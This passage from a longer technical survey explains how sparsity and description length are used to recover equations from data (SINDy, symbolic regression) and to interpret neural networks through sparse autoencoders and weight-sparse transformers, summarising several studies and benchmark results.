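| Matched brackets, two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

MDL did best on all six, although L1 was nearly as good on the two simplest. The exact size of the larger gaps means little, because most of the L1 and L2 networks gave some possible symbol a probability of zero. This makes the code length infinite, so the researchers replaced those zeros with 10^(−10).

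The comparison also favored MDL because four of the six initial networks came from earlier searches with an MDL objective. The other two, for nested sums and toy English, are better evidence because the researchers built them by hand. MDL shortened their descriptions from 967 to 431 bits and from 870 to 414, with little or no loss of accuracy. Under L1, the descriptions grew to 1,268 and 1,215 bits.

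In a second experiment, the search could change only the weights and biases. All the methods then stayed within 0.2% of the optimum on the two simplest languages, but L1 was still 12.7% above it on toy English, compared with 0.8% for MDL.

Abudy and colleagues also trained the correct networks for three of the languages by gradient descent. The networks ended up 0.5%, 0.9% and 5.0% above the optimum with L1, but only 0.2%, 0.1% and 1.0% above it without any penalty. MDL could not be tested this way because its code length does not change smoothly with the weights. They fixed the strength of the penalty at 1, although practitioners usually tune it, and ran each experiment with a single random seed. A weaker penalty would probably have done less harm, but any L1 penalty pulls every non-zero weight toward zero, including those that are already correct.

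These results are compatible with Musat's theorem, which assumes that the weights have limited precision but allows networks of any size. In the experiments by Abudy and colleagues, a small weight could be a long and complicated fraction, and L1 regularization did not penalize the extra digits.

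## What sparse methods have found in data

The fairest tests of a sparse method use data from a known source. Researchers generate numbers from an equation, then see whether the method can recover the equation from those numbers. Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation of how a neural network works inside, but researchers can check a proposed explanation by deleting parts of the network and seeing what it can no longer do.

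### Recovering the Lorenz equations

The Lorenz system is a simple model of convection in the atmosphere. It has three variables, which change at the rates

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The system is chaotic, so two nearly identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. In the long run, however, the paths trace out the same shape, called the attractor.

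Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, recovered these equations from a simulated path. Their method is called SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, and works as follows:

1. Record x, y and z at many successive moments (here 100,000), along with their rates of change.
2. Build a library of candidate terms. For the Lorenz data, it consisted of products of powers of x, y and z up to the fifth order, such as x, xz and x²y³. There are 56 of these, counting the constant.
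3. Use least squares to fit each rate of change as a weighted sum of all the terms.
4. Set every coefficient below a chosen cutoff to zero, refit the others, and repeat until the set of terms stops changing.

SINDy was used to fit three equations with 56 candidate terms each. Only seven of the 168 coefficients should be nonzero, and SINDy kept the right seven and estimated them to within 0.03%. By the rule of thumb for sparse models, it takes 39 bits to identify the seven terms and 58 bits to specify their coefficients, or 97 bits in total, compared with about 1,400 bits for all 168 coefficients.

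Unlike an L1 penalty, the cutoff does not shrink the coefficients it keeps, but both depend on the units. If we recorded all three variables in units a hundred times smaller, the coefficients of xy and xz would drop in size from 1 to 0.01, and a cutoff of 0.1 would delete them.

Brunton and colleagues also added random errors to the rates of change. Even when the errors had a variance of 10, SINDy found the right terms and reproduced the attractor. As the noise increased further, it picked wrong terms before the coefficients became very inaccurate. This test was easier than most real ones because the values of x, y and z were exact. An experimenter usually must calculate rates of change from differences between measured values. If each value has an error of 0.01 and the measurements are 0.001 time units apart, the calculated rates have errors of about 14. Brunton and colleagues recommend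 smoothing such data first.

### Choosing the terms and the coordinates

According to *Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018), SINDy can succeed if the measurements include the right variables and the library can express the true equations. But a library that is too large can make the answer ambiguous. For one system of three linear equations, SINDy found the right answer with terms up to the second or third order, but the answer became ambiguous with fourth- and fifth-order terms. This happens because the system's solutions are combinations of exponentials, and products of exponentials can imitate other exponentials.

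A harder test was fluid flow past a cylinder, where vortices break away from alternate sides. The laws of fluid motion contain quadratic terms, yet the onset of the vortices looks like a process with cubic terms. The eventual explanation used coordinates x and y for the vortices and z for the change in the average flow. Once the flow has settled, z stays close to x² + y², so the quadratic term xz nearly equals the cubic term x(x² + y²).

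SINDy found the quadratic equations when the simulated data included the period before the flow settled, but produced cubic ones when that period was left out. Brunton and colleagues point out that experts needed nearly 30 years to work out these dynamics. But the analysts supplied much of the answer themselves, because the third coordinate came from the research that had worked them out.

The choice of coordinates also determines how sparse a system is. The Hopf system, a standard model of how a steady state turns into a regular oscillation, has eight terms when written in x and y but only three when written as a distance from the centre and an angle. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) presents a version of SINDy that learns the coordinates together with the equations. It also lists extensions to partial differential equations, to systems that switch between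 different laws, and to equations containing ratios of polynomials. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) adapts the approach to noisy data, but still assumes that a few terms from a suitable library can describe the system.

### Ranking formulas by description length

Symbolic regression searches for formulas built from operations the analyst supplies, such as +, × and exp, instead of choosing terms from a fixed library. The bell curve e^(−x²/2), for example, takes only a few operations to write, though no finite sum of powers of x equals it. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and a long enough formula can fit any data. The program therefore needs a way to weigh accuracy against simplicity.

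*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) measures both in bits. A formula that uses n different symbols k times in total takes k log2 n bits, and a whole number m takes log2(1 + |m|) bits. The formula for kinetic energy, mv²/2, uses four symbols (m, v, × and ÷) six times, which takes 12 bits. The number 2 takes another 1.6, so the total is 13.6 bits. This count leaves out the bits needed to specify which four symbols the formula uses, but it is quick to calculate.

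The number of bits needed to encode a prediction error is roughly the base-2 logarithm of its size, measured in units of about a billionth. An error a thousand times larger takes only about 10 more bits, while its square, which least squares penalizes, is a million times larger. A few bad measurements therefore distort the result much less than they would with least squares.

The program keeps each formula unless another is both shorter and more accurate. Given data on kinetic energy, it produced four such formulas, including Einstein's and the approximation mv²/2. To shorten the search, it first trains a neural network to imitate the data and looks for structure in the network's predictions. For instance, if the unknown formula has the form g(h(x, y), z), the ratio of its slopes in the x and y directions does not depend on z. When the program finds this pattern, it can search for g and h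 separately.

Udrescu and colleagues tested the program on 100 physics formulas that an earlier version had also solved. It found 73 of them when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 27 at lower noise levels. It also solved four of 17 formulas that the earlier version could not solve. One of the formulas it missed contained tanh, which was not among the supplied operations, so the program would have had to find a longer equivalent.

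Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, argue that a program should choose a formula by a single measure. Their Bayesian machine scientist minimises a description length in nats. This is half the BIC, which covers the data and the parameters, plus −ln p(formula), the length of the formula itself. They based p(formula) on how often each operation occurs in a collection of existing formulas.

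They compared the Bayesian machine scientist with PySR, a popular program that by default selects a formula where a small increase in complexity gives a large drop in error. The data were scattered around a constant value of 31, with three sample sizes and four noise levels. The Bayesian machine scientist chose a constant every time, and PySR never did. PySR's default rule can't select a constant because there is no simpler formula to measure a drop in error from. A user could avoid this problem by applying a different selection rule to the formulas PySR finds.

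Random searches can also miss good formulas. Exhaustive Symbolic Regression tries every formula up to a certain size, measured by the total number of operations, variables and parameters. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, puts the practical limit at about size 10, which takes around 200 processor-hours. The time grows so fast with size that even a much more powerful computer could hardly raise the limit by more than one. The method then ranks the formulas by description length, stating each parameter only as precisely as the data justify.

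In one test, it received 100,000 points from an unknown curve without noise and found

y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²).

This is the standard normal curve, because 0.3989 is 1/√(2π) and 0.6065 is 1/√e. Of five other programs, four found only approximations, and one found the right curve in a needlessly long form.

### When the shortest formula is the wrong one

For real data, the shortest description may not be the formula that physicists accept. Standard cosmology predicts how fast the universe was expanding at each redshift z, a measure of how far the expansion has stretched the light that reaches us. In its simplest form,

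(expansion rate)² = a + b(1 + z)³.

Desmond reports that a(1 + z)² gave the shortest description of 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, and that a(1 + z)^(1+z) did so for 1,590 supernovae. The standard formula's description was 7.1 nats longer for the first data set and 4.9 nats longer for the second, and more than 35 formulas gave shorter descriptions of each. Desmond does not conclude that standard cosmology is wrong. The simpler formulas make nearly the same predictions over the range of the data, so their descriptions are shorter mainly because the formulas themselves are shorter.

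A study of galaxies tested modified Newtonian dynamics, a rival to the dark matter hypothesis. The theory predicts how the acceleration of stars depends on the gravity of visible matter. The shortest formulas for the observed data did not have the predicted form at very low accelerations, but neither did the shortest formulas for artificial data generated from a formula with that form. The observations were too noisy and covered too narrow a range to support or refute the prediction.

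With very few data, the result depends mostly on the description language. Only three measured quantities constrain the energy that drove cosmic inflation, a very brief period of rapid expansion after the Big Bang. The shortest formula for this energy was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond considers unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. A code trained on published theories of inflation gave more conventional formulas, such as a(b + (ln φ)²). That code builds in physicists' knowledge, so its preference for conventional formulas is not independent evidence that existing theories are right.

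Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, studied how much noise makes a formula impossible to recover. They generated data from known formulas, added noise, and used the Bayesian machine scientist to look for formulas with a shorter total description than the true one. In one experiment, they made 40 data sets of 100 points at each noise level. They found no shorter description when the noise had a standard deviation below about 0.6. Above 2, they found one for nearly every data set.

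They derived an approximate limit by comparing the true formula with a constant. Let N be the number of data points, V the variance of the true formula's values and s the standard deviation of the noise. When s is large, using the true formula shortens the encoded data by about NV/2s² nats. But if the formula takes Δ more nats to state than a constant and has k parameters, it adds Δ + ((k − 1)/2) ln N nats to the model. The two are equal when

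s² = NV / (2Δ + (k − 1) ln N).

For Δ = 10, k = 3 and 1,000 data points, the noise can have a standard deviation up to 5.4 times that of the formula's values. For 10,000 points, the limit is 16 times. Even below these limits, a formula of intermediate complexity may beat the true one.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues conclude that beyond the limit, no method can identify the true formula from the data alone. This follows if the prior correctly describes where formulas come from, since choosing the most probable formula is then the best strategy. A physicist with good reasons to expect a particular formula can use a prior that makes Δ smaller, and so tolerate more noise. Predictions may remain nearly optimal beyond the limit, because the noise causes far more error than the choice of formula. Close to the limit, very different formulas can have similar description lengths. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo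 think this is usual with real data.

### Recovery rates in 2025 and 2026

A formula can predict well without being the right one. Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, give the example of an object cooling to room temperature. A polynomial chosen by BIC fits the first 35 minutes very well but predicts that the object will later become colder than the room. They therefore count how often a program recovers the original formula, ignoring differences of a constant factor or offset.

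PySR recovered 29% of 1,000 secret formulas. An older program, gplearn, recovered 5%, and three other programs recovered none. All ran with default settings, so better tuning might have improved the scores. In a separate test on formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, PySR almost always succeeded when a formula had one to three operations and almost never when it had more than 13. Noise reduced the recovery rate and more data increased it, but Kahlmeyer and colleagues identify formula length as the main obstacle.

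In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) nearly doubled the number of methods in a standard benchmark and found that none was best on all the data sets.

Language models can suggest formulas, but they may have memorised the answers to well-known problems. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) contains 239 problems designed to prevent this, and the best system in its original tests recovered 31.5% of the formulas. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) later reported single-digit percentages for the methods it compared on this benchmark. The later paper used GPT-5 to judge the answers and added instructions not to alter the correct formula's constants, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

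Letting a language model guide a conventional search seems to work better than having it write the formulas. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), PySR steered by a language model got 95.8% of predictions to within 10% of the right value, compared with 92.2% for PySR alone and 89.2% for a language model that wrote the equations itself. The results varied widely between problems, and the problems were well-known physics formulas. The score also measures how accurate the predictions were, not whether the method recovered the correct formula.

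Some recent tests use models far smaller than the leading ones, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. For example, *L2G-SR* (October 2026) reports the best results so far on *LLM-SRBench* for two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

### Sparse features in images and neural networks

SINDy needs a library written in advance, but a program can learn the library from data. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of image patterns that could build any small patch of a natural photograph, using only a few at a time. Most of the patterns their program learned were short edges and stripes, each with its own position and direction. Many cells in the part of the brain that first processes images respond to similar patterns. Olshausen and Field had built nothing about edges or the brain into the program, so the result was good evidence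 that searching for sparse descriptions can reveal meaningful parts.

A sparse autoencoder applies this idea to the internal state of a neural network. In the small version of GPT-2, the state for each token is a list of 768 numbers, x. An encoder turns x into a longer list of feature activations z, most of them zero. The decoder has a fixed list of 768 numbers, d_i, for each feature and reconstructs the state as

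x ≈ z1 d1 + z2 d2 + z3 d3 + …

Training usually minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus an L1 penalty on the activations. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it represents.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. The decoder is the model, and the feature activations describe the data. If L0 of D features are active and each value takes B bits, one token takes about

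L0 × (B + log2 D) bits.

Researchers have calculated the description length of GPT-2 activations using a sparse autoencoder with 25,000 features, of which 65 are typically active. At seven bits per value, recording which features are active and their values takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for all 768 activation values at the same precision. The decoder adds about 154 million bits at one byte per number, which the savings would offset after about 39,000 tokens.

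This comparison favours the autoencoder, because its reconstruction misses 7% of the variance. If the 768 numbers were independent and normally distributed, an ideal code that allowed the same error would need about 1.9 bits each, or 1,473 in total. Most of the apparent saving may therefore come from accepting less accuracy.

Greater sparsity does not always give a shorter description. In the extreme case, every possible text of 128 tokens has its own feature, so only one feature is active at a time. Identifying that feature takes 1,999 bits and giving its value takes seven, so the formula used by Ayonrinde and colleagues gives 2,006 bits, compared with 1,405 for the ordinary autoencoder. They report 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them.

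### Splitting and absorption

An autoencoder that minimises the number of active features can lower that number by splitting one concept into several. Suppose a network represents concepts A and B, which sometimes occur together. Two features are enough to represent them, but both are active when A and B occur together. If the autoencoder instead uses separate features for "A only", "B only" and "A and B", at most one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite an autoencoder with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

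A related problem, called absorption, arises when one concept includes another. All birds are animals, so a text about a bird should activate both the "animal" and "bird" features. An autoencoder can use one fewer active feature by putting the information about animals into its "bird" feature and leaving "animal" inactive. The "animal" feature then has an unexplained exception for birds.

The table gives the average number of active features and the description length for some simple cases. A and B each occur 10% of the time, and they occur together either 1% or 8% of the time. Animals occur 20% of the time, and half of them are birds. The code describes only which features are active, and it encodes each feature separately except in the last row.

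| Concepts | Features | Active on average | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, independent | A; B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| A and B, independent | A only; B only; both | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| A and B, usually together | A; B | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| A and B, usually together | A only; B only; both | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Animals and birds | animal; bird | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Animals and birds | other animal; bird | 0.20 | 0.94 |
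| Animals and birds | animal; bird, described only for animals | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active features, but it shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough. In that case, "A and B" may well be worth its own feature. For animals and birds, however, absorption still shortens the description if the code treats each feature separately. The natural pair of features gives the shortest description only if the code uses the fact that every bird is an animal. Ayonrinde and colleagues also propose hierarchical autoencoders, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is.

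One study tested description length on images of handwritten digits by comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. Those with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and very sparse ones learned something close to whole digits. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but the images are simple and the researchers judged the features by eye.

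Evidence from language models is mixed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier attempts to trace a model's computations through sparse features. One explained various behaviours of production models but did not fully explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Another needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections. Kirchner's condensation scores for sparse autoencoders were also mixed.

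### Networks with few weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the network itself sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after each training step kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Neurons in such a network have few connections, so it should be easier to work out what each one does.

To test this, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it. They fixed every neuron or channel outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the network used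 it.

One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One channel detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the quoted text is about to end, an attention head uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value determines which mark the model predicts.

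Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. From this, the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new error is a much stronger test of an explanation than describing behaviour already seen.

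But the researchers chose the three circuits they examined closely because those circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of work. A circuit's parts may also do other things outside the chosen task. The main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The bracket circuit has 283 such connections, and another 1,217 are hidden because the explanation leaves some parts out.

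Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. For the same number of non-zero weights, a larger network was both more capable and easier to interpret. But its description is also longer, because a network ten times larger needs about 3.3 more bits to locate each non-zero weight.

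Since large sparse models are impractical, the team also tried to use small ones to explain ordinary models. They trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their internal states. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, it became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect.

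*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It tests one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and the ordinary language model Pythia-70m. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an understandable role of their own, far more than in ordinary models.
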